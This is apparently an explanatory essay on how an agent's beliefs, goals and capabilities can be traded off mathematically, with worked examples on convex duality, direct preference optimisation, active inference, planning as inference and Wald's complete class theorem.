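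For the pilot, two scores are enough to recover K. If rain is worth 1 and dry weather 0, her best score is 0.7, so she can't raise the probability of rain above 0.7. If dry weather is worth 1 and rain 0, her best score is 0.8, so she can't lower the probability of rain below 0.2.

We learn nothing more about her from other utility functions. If rain is worth 10 and dry weather 4, her best score is 4 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2, which we can calculate from the 0.7. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* points out that multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant changes nothing of substance here, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They derive this from axioms about preferences, while here it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

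Conjugation also gives two equivalent ways to compare agents. One agent's capability space contains another's if and only if that agent can score at least as well as the other on every utility function. A second pilot who can set the probability of rain anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 is better than the first at keeping the valley dry and worse at making it rain, so neither pilot's space contains the other's.

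### Recovering capabilities from tests

With more than two outcomes, we need to choose the tests more carefully. Suppose the chess player always plays her best and can choose only whether to face the weak opponent or the strong one. She always beats the weak one, and against the strong one she wins, draws and loses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. She can also choose between them at random, so her capability space is the line segment between these two distributions.

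We can test her with three utility functions, each worth 1 for one result and 0 for the others. Her best scores are 1 for a win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.1 for a loss. These scores don't rule out winning with probability 0.8 and drawing with probability 0.2, which she can't achieve. A fourth utility function, worth 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and −2 for a loss, does rule it out, because its expected value is 0 against either opponent but would be 0.2 with those probabilities. A fifth, with both signs reversed, rules out winning with probability 0.9 and losing with probability 0.1. Together, the five scores determine her capability space exactly.

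*Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* suggests reading evaluations of AI systems in this way, since each one tests how well a system does on some task. A finite number of tests generally gives a region that contains the capability space but may be too large. In an environment with finitely many states and known rules, finitely many well-chosen tests can recover the capability space exactly. But choosing them well takes knowledge. We picked the last two tests for the chess player because we already knew that she draws twice as often as she loses.

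We can answer some safety questions with a single test. For example, to check that an agent can't make an event more than 1% likely, we can give the event a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and see whether the highest expected utility the agent can attain exceeds 0.01.

The reconstruction depends on knowing the best score an agent can attain, which is difficult because a test shows only that the agent can do at least as well as it did. If someone asks the pilot for rain and she flies only half the time, she scores 0.45, and an observer who took this as her best would wrongly conclude that she couldn't reach 0.7.

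Knowing an agent's best score on every utility function doesn't reveal whether it can mix its options. A pilot who must either always fly or never fly can't give rain a probability of 0.45, but she has the same best score on every utility function as a pilot who can. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) therefore distinguishes two ways of ranking systems by capability. On the stronger ranking, a more capable system must be able to reproduce every decision rule of the less capable one. The weaker ranking compares expected losses, which identify only the closed convex envelope of what a system can do, so it doesn't distinguish a system that can mix its options from one that has the same options but can't mix them.

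We can't infer what the pilot wants from her capability space or from h. Both can be the same for a pilot working for farmers and one working for a wedding planner. h gives a score for every utility function without singling out the pilot's own. To learn about her goals, we have to see which distribution she chooses. If she always flies, we can infer that she likes rain at least as much as dry weather, but not how much more, because any preference for rain makes flying her best choice.

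### A second pair, with a base distribution

The strength of a preference does affect behaviour if departing from a default has a cost. Let base(x) be the default probability of each outcome, and let the cost of moving to a distribution q be its relative entropy from the base, KL(q‖base). This cost also has a conjugate:

ln E[exp(u)] = max over q of [⟨q, u⟩ − KL(q‖base)]

The left side is the logarithm of the average of exp(u(x)), weighted by the base probabilities. Mathematicians call the equation the Gibbs variational principle or the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

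To see why it holds, call the average Z and define

q*(x) = base(x) × exp(u(x)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives u(x) = ln(q*(x)/base(x)) + ln Z. If we substitute this for u in the expression we want to maximise, the base cancels and leaves

ln Z − KL(q‖q*)

Since the relative entropy is zero when q is q* and positive otherwise, the maximum is ln Z, and only q* reaches it.

Suppose two outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, and each has a base probability of 0.5. The left side is ln(0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.620. The table gives the right side for several choices of q.

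| q | Expected utility | Relative entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1 / 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

If the base distribution is uniform, q* is the target distribution from the earlier translation of goals into probabilities, with b = 1. The formula for q* also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(u) in place of the likelihood, and some theorists use this to treat planning as a kind of inference.

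The conjugate relationship runs the other way too:

KL(q‖base) = max over u of [⟨q, u⟩ − ln E[exp(u)]]

When every base probability is positive, this links each utility function, up to an added constant, to one distribution that gives every outcome positive probability. Each outcome's probability is the slope of ln E[exp(u)] with respect to that outcome's utility. In the example, raising the first utility from 1 to 1.01 raises ln E[exp(u)] by about 0.0073, which is the change in utility times the first outcome's probability, 0.731. The pilot's best score also has slopes, but they stay the same as her liking for rain grows because she keeps choosing 0.7.

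### Caution and pessimism

In the formula, the base can represent a default way of acting or an agent's beliefs. If it represents beliefs, replacing u with −u and reversing the signs describes a cautious agent:

−ln E[exp(−u)] = min over q of [⟨q, u⟩ + KL(q‖base)]

Suppose an investment will pay 1 or 0 units of money, and an investor thinks these equally likely. She dislikes risk, and her utility for a payoff of x is −exp(−x). The left side of the formula, with u as the payoff, is the guaranteed payment she values exactly as much as the investment. Here it is 0.380, below the average payoff of 0.5.

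The right side describes a second investor, who cares only about the average payoff but doesn't fully trust her probabilities. She considers the average payoff under other distributions and adds the relative entropy, so that distributions far from her original estimate count for less. The worst case gives the payoff of 1 a probability of 0.269, so the average payoff is 0.269 and the relative entropy is 0.111, for a total of 0.380.

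The two investors value every investment identically, so we can't tell from their choices between investments whether an investor dislikes risk or distrusts her own estimates. The 0.269 is also the first investor's risk-neutral probability. An extra unit of money is worth exp(−1), or 0.368, times as much to her when the investment pays out as when it doesn't. Weighting her probabilities by these relative values and normalizing gives 0.269 and 0.731.

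Economists use two other operations to represent caution. A utility transform changes the value of each payoff, and a probability distortion changes the chances. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 or nothing. Someone who values money by its square root gets an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and would exchange the toss for $25. Someone who counts dollars at face value but squares the chance of winning also values it at 0.25 × $100 = $25. The two methods are not interchangeable, because if we add $100 to both results, the first person values the toss at about $146 and the second at $125. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (Chambers, Liu and Wang, 2025) establishes a mathematical duality between the two operations. This duality is between ways of modifying a gamble, not between an agent's beliefs and its goals.

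### Recovering a utility function from a distribution

Now let the base represent a default way of acting. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) describes an agent as an information channel of limited capacity, which pays for departing from its default. A number β measures how cheap information is, and the agent maximises

⟨q, u⟩ − KL(q‖base) / β

The best distribution is now proportional to base(x) × exp(β × u(x)). If two actions each have a base probability of 0.5 and their utilities are 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.525 when β is 0.1 and 0.99995 when β is 10. The paper treats habit and perfect rationality as the two extremes of β.

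Rearranging the formula recovers the utility function from the agent's behaviour:

u(x) = ln(q(x)/base(x)) / β + a constant

Suppose β is 1 and the agent chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Dividing each probability by 0.5, its value under a uniform choice, and taking logarithms gives 0.380 and −0.620. These differ by 1, the original gap in utility. Adding ln Z, which is 0.620, recovers the original utilities, 1 and 0.

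Recovering the utilities from behaviour requires knowing the base, which is the agent's default probabilities. If the default was 0.731 and 0.269, an agent that still acts with those probabilities is indifferent between the two actions. If the default was 0.9 and 0.1, the agent moved towards the second action, which must be worth about 1.2 more than the first. We can multiply each action's base probability by any positive number k(x), rescale the results to sum to 1, and subtract ln k(x) from βu(x) without changing the agent's behaviour. This is the same trade-off as the one between the engineer's beliefs and values, except that here we exchange utility for a default rather than a belief about the world.

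We need to know β too, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves the behaviour the same. Recovering the utilities also gets harder in practice as β grows. If an agent always picks the better action, as the pilot does, we can learn the order of its utilities from its choices but not the gap between them.

The logarithm depends on the penalty being relative entropy. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) considers agents whose penalty uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. For two actions one unit apart, this is the amount of probability that moves. Suppose the agent starts with probability 0.5 on each action, and the penalty is 2 units of utility per unit of probability moved. The agent keeps its starting probabilities if the actions' utilities differ by less than 2 and always takes the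 better action if they differ by more, so an observer can tell from its behaviour only whether the difference is above or below 2.

Finding a utility function this way is not evidence of a goal, because one exists whenever the base and q give positive probability to the same outcomes. For example, if someone bends a fair coin so that it lands heads with probability 0.731, the formula gives heads 1 more unit of utility than tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has stricter conditions, since some patterns of preference fit no utility function.

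### Language models as reward models

The best-known use of this recovery is direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models that Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. After training it on a large body of text, developers usually tune it to give answers that people prefer. A common method was to ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a separate reward model to predict their judgments, and then tune the language model to get a high reward without changing too much. If relative entropy measures the change, the best tuned model is q*, with the original model as the base.

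Rafailov and colleagues reversed the calculation, writing the reward of an answer as ln(q/base)/β plus a constant. This expresses the reward using the language model's own probabilities, so they didn't need a separate reward model. The constant depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 0.02 and answer B 0.04, and the tuned model gives them 0.06 and 0.03. Tuning has multiplied A's probability by 3 and B's by 0.75. If β is 1, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(3/0.75), or ln 4. The method assumes that people prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−difference in reward)), which here is 0.8. If people prefer A more often than that, training increases A's probability relative to B's.

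"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" describes a language model as a reward model, which is true only in comparison with the original model. If the tuned model gives A twice the probability of B, we can't infer which has the higher reward until we know the original probabilities, for example that B was twice as likely as A. The log-ratio between the two models' probabilities measures what tuning changed, whatever caused the change. If developers accidentally tuned the model on spam, the same formula would assign high rewards to spam.

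A recovered reward also isn't necessarily a good one to pursue. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers agents that pursue a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. Its results indicate that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Lowering β in the formula for q* is one way to limit the agent, because it keeps the agent closer to its default.

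The base also affects what tuning can achieve. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse tuning from a free-energy perspective and argue that it is too coarse to equate supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with imitation, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, with discovery. The formula for q* shows why the distinction between eliciting and creating a capability can be hard to draw. If β is 1 and the original model gives a correct answer a probability of one in a billion, the answer needs a reward about 20.7 higher than the alternatives to become as likely as all of them together. Tuning that reached q* would then make an answer that was practically absent common, though in principle it would only reweight what the model could already produce. If the original probability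 is zero, no finite reward can raise it.

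## Does acting to make predictions come true amount to maximising utility?

Acting to make predictions come true amounts to maximising expected utility only if the agent aims at a target distribution that it keeps separate from its world model and compares its options by cross-entropy alone. Active inference adds other terms to this comparison. A related method, planning as inference, has the agent suppose that it has succeeded and work out what it probably did, which can lead it to count on good luck.

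### How an active inference agent chooses

A mouse is at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains food, and the mouse thinks the food is equally likely to be in either arm. It can eat a crumb at the junction, which is worth 0.5 to it, or read a sign that shows which arm has the food. Reading the sign is worth nothing in itself, and this is the mouse's last move, so it can't act on what it reads.

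Active inference gives the mouse a generative model, which specifies how likely each observation is in each hidden state of the maze and how actions change that state. The mouse uses the model to infer the hidden state from its observations. Exact inference by Bayes' rule is often too slow, so the mouse searches a simpler set of distributions for the one with the lowest variational free energy. Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) that this distribution is the closest in the set to the exact answer, as measured by relative entropy.

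The mouse's goal is a target distribution over observations, which the literature calls its prior preferences. For each plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the mouse predicts what it would observe and calculates a score called expected free energy, or G. Lower scores are better. In its basic form,

G = KL(Q(o)‖P*(o)) + Σ Q(s) × H(o given s)

Q(s) and Q(o) are the probabilities of each hidden state and each observation under the plan, P*(o) is the target, and H is entropy. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the target. The second, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the mouse knew the hidden state.

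If we translate the mouse's utilities into a target with b = 1, the crumb gets a probability of 0.45 and each of the two possible messages on the sign gets 0.27.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the crumb | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Read a reliable sign | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Read a sign that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

A mouse that maximises expected utility eats the crumb. An active inference mouse reads the reliable sign, even though it will never use the information. We can see why by expanding the relative entropy:

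G = ln Z − expected utility − information gain

Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. It equals the average reduction in the mouse's uncertainty about the hidden state after an observation. The reliable sign removes all of that uncertainty, which is ln 2 or 0.69 nats, and this outweighs the crumb's 0.5 units of utility. Doubling all the mouse's utilities would make it choose the crumb instead.

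We therefore have to drop both the ambiguity and the risk's entropy term to get expected utility from G. This leaves the cross-entropy, which *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes as an expected utility whose reward is the logarithm of the target. Some versions of G also subtract a novelty term for learning the model's fixed parameters, and we have to drop that too.

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, note that removing all the information-seeking terms leaves risk alone, an objective known as KL control. This is still not expected utility, because an agent that minimises relative entropy may throw games to match its target. If we remove the risk instead, the agent simply learns as much as it can, as in the statistical theory of experimental design.

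*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) claims that expected free energy (G) makes behaviour optimal under both Bayesian decision theory and experimental design. But behaviour that optimises the sum of two objectives need not be optimal for either. The mouse, for example, gives up the crumb for information it can't use. The justification for variational free energy also doesn't carry over to G. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that G, despite its name, is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and that researchers generally adopt it because its terms have an appealing interpretation.

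### The dark-room objection

An old objection to theories of this kind is that an agent seeking only to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model predicts regular meals would be very surprised to starve in the dark. In terms of G, the dark room has no ambiguity, but if the target gives darkness a probability of 0.01, the risk is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The room also offers nothing to learn.

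The reply is correct, but the animal's wants come from the target distribution. If the target gave darkness a probability of 0.9, the risk would be only 0.11 and the animal might well stay. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) accept that goals don't emerge from minimising free energy alone. They compare specifying a preference distribution to designing a reward function.

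The prediction of regular meals also has to stay fixed whatever the evidence, unlike an ordinary forecast, if it is to keep the animal looking for food. An animal that learned from experience would come to expect darkness if it spent long enough in the room, and it would stop being surprised. The need for a fixed prediction fits Richard Ngo's view that goals are rigid beliefs.

In a 2026 version of their paper, Champion and colleagues explicitly separate an agent's predictions from its preferences. A forecast distribution predicts the future, and a target distribution, which is not part of the generative model, encodes what the agent wants to reach. They note that some earlier work equated an agent's preferences with the probabilities its model gives to observations. Once we separate the two, an active inference agent has a world model and a goal, as an expected-utility maximiser does.

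### Is expected utility a special case of active inference?

Some proponents claim that active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the claim using the proponents' own examples. In one, a mouse in a maze has two moves. Entering the correct arm is worth 1, entering the wrong arm is worth −1, and the mouse can't leave an arm after entering it. It can instead use its first move to read a sign.

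An earlier analysis held that an expected-utility agent would be indifferent between reading the sign and staying put, because it doesn't care about information. Kuhn replies that the agent should compare whole strategies. Choosing an arm blindly has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −1 = 0. Reading the sign and then going to the correct arm has an expected utility of 1, so the agent reads the sign.

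In a variant, the mouse can leave a wrong arm and can collect the reward in both periods. Guessing then yields a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, while reading the sign first guarantees 1. A mouse whose utility equals the reward is indifferent, but a risk-averse mouse prefers to read the sign. For example, if its utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and reading the sign has a utility of 1. Under expected utility theory, information therefore has value whenever the agent can use it, without a separate term for curiosity.

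Kuhn's third example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of one, which is 1 km high, and a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of the other, which is 1.5 km high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, an outcome worth 0. An active inference agent whose target uses height as utility is indifferent, while a risk-averse expected-utility agent prefers the lower mountain. But this only shows that height is the wrong utility for a risk-averse agent. Both climbs have the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose target uses the square root of height also prefers the lower mountain. Kuhn recognises that the two theories could agree if active inference allowed agents their own utility functions, but doubts this would suit its physicalist philosophy.

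Experiments by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, seem at first to support the proponents. They compared several planners in three simulated environments:

- T-maze (200 episodes): the agent must reach the rewarded arm. It can visit a cue that reveals which arm this is, and its moves always work.
- Reactivity Maze (200 episodes): a knob sets how often moves work. The full reward of 1 requires the highest setting and the correct location, which a cue reveals. A safe exit pays 0.33.
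- DoorKey (100 episodes): the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it sees only a 3 × 3 area around itself.

| Planner | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Target with an entropy correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Target with information-seeking terms | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | Not run |
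| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Not run |

Neither planner without information-seeking terms ever visited the cue in the first two environments, but their plans can't make later actions depend on the cue's message. These planners can consider "visit the cue, then go left", which works half the time, but not "visit the cue, then go where it points". An expected-utility maximiser that chooses among full policies can consider the second option, which is how Kuhn's mouse gets its expected utility of 1. In the T-maze, the information-seeking terms compensate for this restriction, so the results don't show that expected utility undervalues information.

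The Reactivity Maze shows a similar limit in standard active inference. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that G scores fixed sequences of actions and doesn't represent how later actions would depend on what the agent observes. The agent visited the cue in only 66% of episodes with the standard planner, but in every episode with sophisticated inference, which also predicts what the agent will come to believe. In DoorKey, the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, and the information-seeking terms made no difference to its success rate.

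Nuijten and colleagues build on a theorem that de Vries and colleagues published, without simulations, in 2025. In the theorem, the generative model is multiplied by the target distribution and by three further factors, called epistemic priors. One of them gives a plan a weight of exp(H), where H is the entropy of the states the plan could lead to. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model minimises the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which grows with how much the agent's beliefs change.

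The theorem extends the translation of goals into probabilities by showing that even a preference for information can be written as a prior. But the priors it uses depend on predictions the agent is still working out, so they are not beliefs the agent already held. De Vries and colleagues also chose these priors so that the calculation would produce G, so the theorem doesn't explain why an agent should minimise G.

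### Which targets are possible?

The mouse's target covered observations, but some versions of active inference define it over hidden states. Using both kinds of target in one model can lead to contradictions. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The first observation has a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. If the agent wants to see the first observation with probability 0.8, a matching target over states would need probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. Whatever states the agent aims for, the probability of the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

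This also limits the utilities we can translate, though an expected-utility maximiser has no such limit. With b = 1, a target of 0.6 and 0.4 corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, while 0.8 and 0.2 would need a difference of 1.39. We could make the larger difference fit by lowering b, but information would then count for more in G.

The problem disappears if each state produces its own distinct observation, or if we define the target over observations alone. Champion and colleagues stress that working versions of active inference exist for either kind of target. But the two kinds give different scores, and when the targets are compatible, the score based on states is never lower than the score based on observations. Champion and colleagues find a derivation only for the score based on states, and it assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. The score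 based on observations, which contains expected utility as a separate term, is supported only by its intuitive appeal.

Behaviour also depends on how concentrated the target is. Torresan and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that had to get from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner. Some agents had a hard target, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a soft target, which spread it over nearby squares too. Half of the agents also had a different target for each step, to guide them along a route. There were 10 agents of each kind, and each had 200 episodes of five steps. Six of the 256 plans the agents considered reached the goal.

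With a hard target for each step, all 10 agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft targets took longer to learn and sometimes failed later. Without step-by-step targets, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes. Soft-target agents reached the goal 15% of the time and hard-target agents 14.2%. These figures seem to count individual steps, and the maximum would be 20% because only the last step of an episode can be at the goal. With 10 agents of each kind, a gap this small is weak evidence that soft targets help.

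Agents without step-by-step targets often gave good scores to plans that failed. They had rarely tried these plans, so they were unsure where the plans led. A spread-out forecast is closer in relative entropy to a concentrated target than a confident forecast of the wrong square is. Suppose the target gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An unfamiliar plan that could lead to any square with equal probability has a risk of 1.91. A familiar plan that reaches the goal 40% of the time and otherwise ends on one particular wrong square has a risk of 2.12. An agent minimising risk therefore prefers the unfamiliar plan, though it reaches the goal only 11% of the time. An agent minimising cross-entropy would prefer the familiar plan, which scores 2.80 against 4.10 for the unfamiliar one.

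Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore. This drive may help an agent that will later use what it learns, but it also means that the risk term measures more than how well a plan serves the agent's goal.

### Planning as inference

Planning as inference uses Bayes' rule to choose an action. Suppose that a success signal follows each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u), where u is the outcome's utility. The agent assumes that the signal has occurred and infers which action it probably took, using exp(u) as the likelihood. Actions that lead to good outcomes become more probable because those outcomes make the signal more likely.

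The connection between choosing and inferring is older than this method. *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who noticed that the equations for estimating the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise have the same structure as those for controlling one.

Suppose a radar operator tracks an object whose random drift adds 1 to the variance of its position at each step. The radar's measurements have an error variance of 1. If the operator's prediction has a variance of P before a measurement, the next prediction has a variance of P/(P + 1) + 1. Starting from 1, the variance goes to 1.5, then 1.6, then 1.615.

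Now suppose a controller can move an object along a line. The cost at each step is the square of the object's distance from zero plus the square of the distance she moves it. If the lowest possible cost from the next step onwards is S times the squared distance from zero, then the lowest cost from the current step is (S/(S + 1) + 1) times the squared distance. This multiplier is 1 at the deadline, and at successively earlier steps it also goes to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. This sequence describes cost and runs backward in time, whereas the earlier one describes uncertainty and runs forward.

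The difference in direction makes Kalman's duality hard to extend to other systems. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) explains that the matching control problem runs backward in time, while the control may depend only on past observations.

Emanuel Todorov found a more general duality in 2008, which replaces variance with probability. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) sets out its assumptions. A system has default probabilities for moving between states. The controller can replace them with any others, but pays the relative entropy of the new probabilities from the default ones as well as the cost of each state visited. Let V(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−V(x)). Then

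z(x) = exp(−cost of x) × Σ p(next state given x) × z(next state)

The equation has the same form as the one for a backward message in filtering, which is the probability of all later observations given the current state. In filtering, the likelihood of the current observation takes the place of exp(−cost). *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) describes the value function as the logarithm of this backward message.

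Suppose an unsteered boat is equally likely to drift into harbour or onto rocks, and hitting the rocks has a cost of 2. Then z is 1 at the harbour and exp(−2), or 0.135, at the rocks. At the start, z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.568, so the lowest expected total cost is −ln 0.568, or 0.57. The captain achieves this by steering so that the boat reaches harbour with probability 0.5 × 1/0.568, or 0.88.

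Now suppose nobody is steering. Someone on shore hears a bell that is certain to ring if the boat reaches harbour and has a 0.135 chance of ringing if it hits the rocks. By Bayes' rule, she concludes that the boat reached harbour with probability 0.88. This is the same calculation that gave 0.88 for the captain's behaviour, but here it gives the listener's belief.

Todorov's duality removes the restrictions on Kalman's, but it also reverses the relation between cost and variance. A steep cost corresponds to a large variance in Kalman's duality, but to a narrow probability distribution, and therefore a small variance, in Todorov's. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022) compares two dualities that differ in a similar way. In one, the value function is minus the logarithm of a probability density, and in the other it is an expected variance. Estimation and control theory therefore gives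 us more than one way to translate values into beliefs.

### Predicting good luck

Todorov's duality requires that the captain can change the boat's chances and is penalised for doing so. If she has no rudder but still plans as if the boat will reach harbour with probability 0.88, she is assuming good luck.

Planning as inference makes this mistake when an agent conditions on success without holding its world model fixed. Suppose an agent can take a gamble worth +2 or −2 at even odds, or a safe option worth 0.5. The gamble's expected utility is 0, so the safe option is better. But conditioning on the success signal ranks acts by the average of exp(u), whose logarithm is

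ln(0.5 × exp(2) + 0.5 × exp(−2)) = 1.33

for the gamble and 0.5 for the safe option. If the agent initially considered both acts equally likely, it now assigns the gamble a probability of 0.70. It also believes that if it gambles it will win with probability 0.98, because winning is the best explanation for the success signal. The score of 1.33 is the expected utility at these improved odds, minus the relative entropy between the improved odds and the real ones.

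The mistake disappears when every act has a certain outcome, because the logarithm of exp(u) is then u. It also becomes less serious as utilities get smaller. If we divide all the utilities by 10, the gamble scores 0.02 and the safe option 0.05, so the agent chooses correctly. But changing the unit of utility shouldn't change the choice.

We fix the problem by letting the agent change only the probabilities of its own acts. The gamble's outcome probabilities stay at 0.5, so the gamble's score is its expected utility of 0. If we also subtract the relative entropy of the agent's new act probabilities with respect to its initial ones, each act's best probability is proportional to the exponential of that act's expected utility. This gives 0.62 for the safe option and 0.38 for the gamble.

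Nuijten and colleagues credit Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues with a correction of this kind for longer plans, based on the observation that an agent can't manipulate the noise in its environment. This is the entropy correction in the table of experiments, and it raised the success rate in DoorKey from 4% to 89%. But the uncorrected planner isn't always reckless. It took the safe exit in every episode of the Reactivity Maze.

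Kuhn's attempt to connect expected utility with active inference has the same problem. Kuhn describes an agent with limited ability to deliberate, which maximises expected utility minus the relative entropy of its predicted outcomes from their original probabilities. He takes the best prediction as the agent's target and argues that minimising relative entropy from this target gives the same behaviour as active inference when the agent can observe the state. When it can't, the two scores differ by the ambiguity term.

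The argument assumes that the target is the same whichever act the agent chooses, but the paraglider's target depends on which mountain she climbs. It gives zero probability to the top of the mountain she doesn't climb. If we apply the original formula to each climb, with height as utility and b = 1, the lower mountain scores 0.71 and the higher one 0.87. The bounded agent therefore chooses the riskier climb, while the active inference agent is indifferent.

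The repair therefore separates the agent's world model from its goal again, even if we write both as probability distributions.

### Does Wald's theorem make priors and costs interchangeable?

Some writers on active inference cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, to argue that prior beliefs and cost functions are interchangeable. If they were, we could describe any agent by its priors alone.

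Wald's theorem takes a loss function as given. This function assigns a number to how bad each act is in each state of the world. A policy, which statisticians call a decision rule, is admissible if no other policy has an expected loss that is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. If there are finitely many states, and the agent can choose any of finitely many policies or mix them at random, the theorem implies that every admissible policy minimises expected loss for some prior over the states.

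We can apply this to the engineer who hears from the investor before she chooses. As before, the investor commits with probability 0.8 if the start-up would succeed and 0.4 if it would fail. Her loss in each state is the utility of the best act minus the utility of the act she chooses. This loss is 8 if she takes the job when the start-up would succeed, and 1 if she joins when it would fail.

| Rule | Expected loss if it would succeed | Expected loss if it would fail | Prior probabilities of success for which the rule is best |
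|---|---|---|---|
| Always join | 0 | 1 | 0.27 or more |
| Join only if the investor commits | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Always take the job | 8 | 0 | 0.06 or less |
| Join only if the investor doesn't commit | 6.4 | 0.6 | None |

For each of the first three rules, there is a prior that makes that rule the best choice. But the theorem doesn't show that the engineer holds such a prior, and it doesn't identify a unique one. For example, if she follows the investor's lead, any prior between 0.06 and 0.27 would make that the best choice.

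The last rule shows why priors can't replace the loss function. Doing the opposite of what the investor does is worse in both states than following the investor, so no prior makes it the best rule. A different loss function could explain why she would choose it, for example if she would rather join a company that fails.

Wald's priors also differ from the prior preferences of active inference. His are beliefs about which state the world is in, such as whether the start-up would succeed, while prior preferences are targets for what the agent will observe. We can translate a utility function into such a target using the exponential formula, without Wald's theorem.

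The theorem is about finding a prior once we know the losses. If we know neither, we can explain any of the first three rules with any prior that gives both states a positive probability, by rescaling probabilities and utilities state by state and changing the losses to match.

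## Can behaviour show what an agent believes and what it wants?

Behaviour alone can't show what an agent believes or what it wants. For any policy, we can find a utility function that explains it whatever the agent believes, and for almost any policy, we can also find beliefs that explain it without changing what the agent wants. To infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, we have to assume something about what it wants, and vice versa.

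### A utility function for any policy

Suppose a night watchman checks the front door when it rains and the back door when it doesn't. A utility function could assign 1 to every history in which he always does this and 0 to every other history. He can follow this policy whatever happens, so its expected utility is 1, and any policy that might depart from it has a lower expected utility. This is true whatever he believes about burglars or the weather.

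The construction works because the utility depends on the watchman's own moves. Suppose instead that he cares only about whether there is a burglary, and believes that checking the back door makes one less likely in any weather. If he dislikes burglaries, he should always check the back door, and if he likes them, he should always check the front. His actual habit fits only if he is indifferent to them. We can rule out many utility functions by limiting what they depend on, but any such limit is an assumption about his values.

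The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and a hidden signal that marks success. The description fits if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

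Every system fits some description of this kind, although it may be a trivial one in which all policies do equally well. If the policy is deterministic, there is also a description for which it is the only optimal policy, such as an environment where the first departure from it ends all hope of success. A random policy can't be the only optimum, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that must do equally well. (This can fail for agents with limited memory, which sometimes do best by randomising.)

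We therefore can't identify agents just by checking whether some goal and some beliefs fit their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are better, and suspect that "it believes it must act exactly as it does" will rarely be a useful explanation. For example, we had to know the watchman's policy before we could write down his utility function, so the function can't help us predict what he will do.

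### Beliefs for almost any policy

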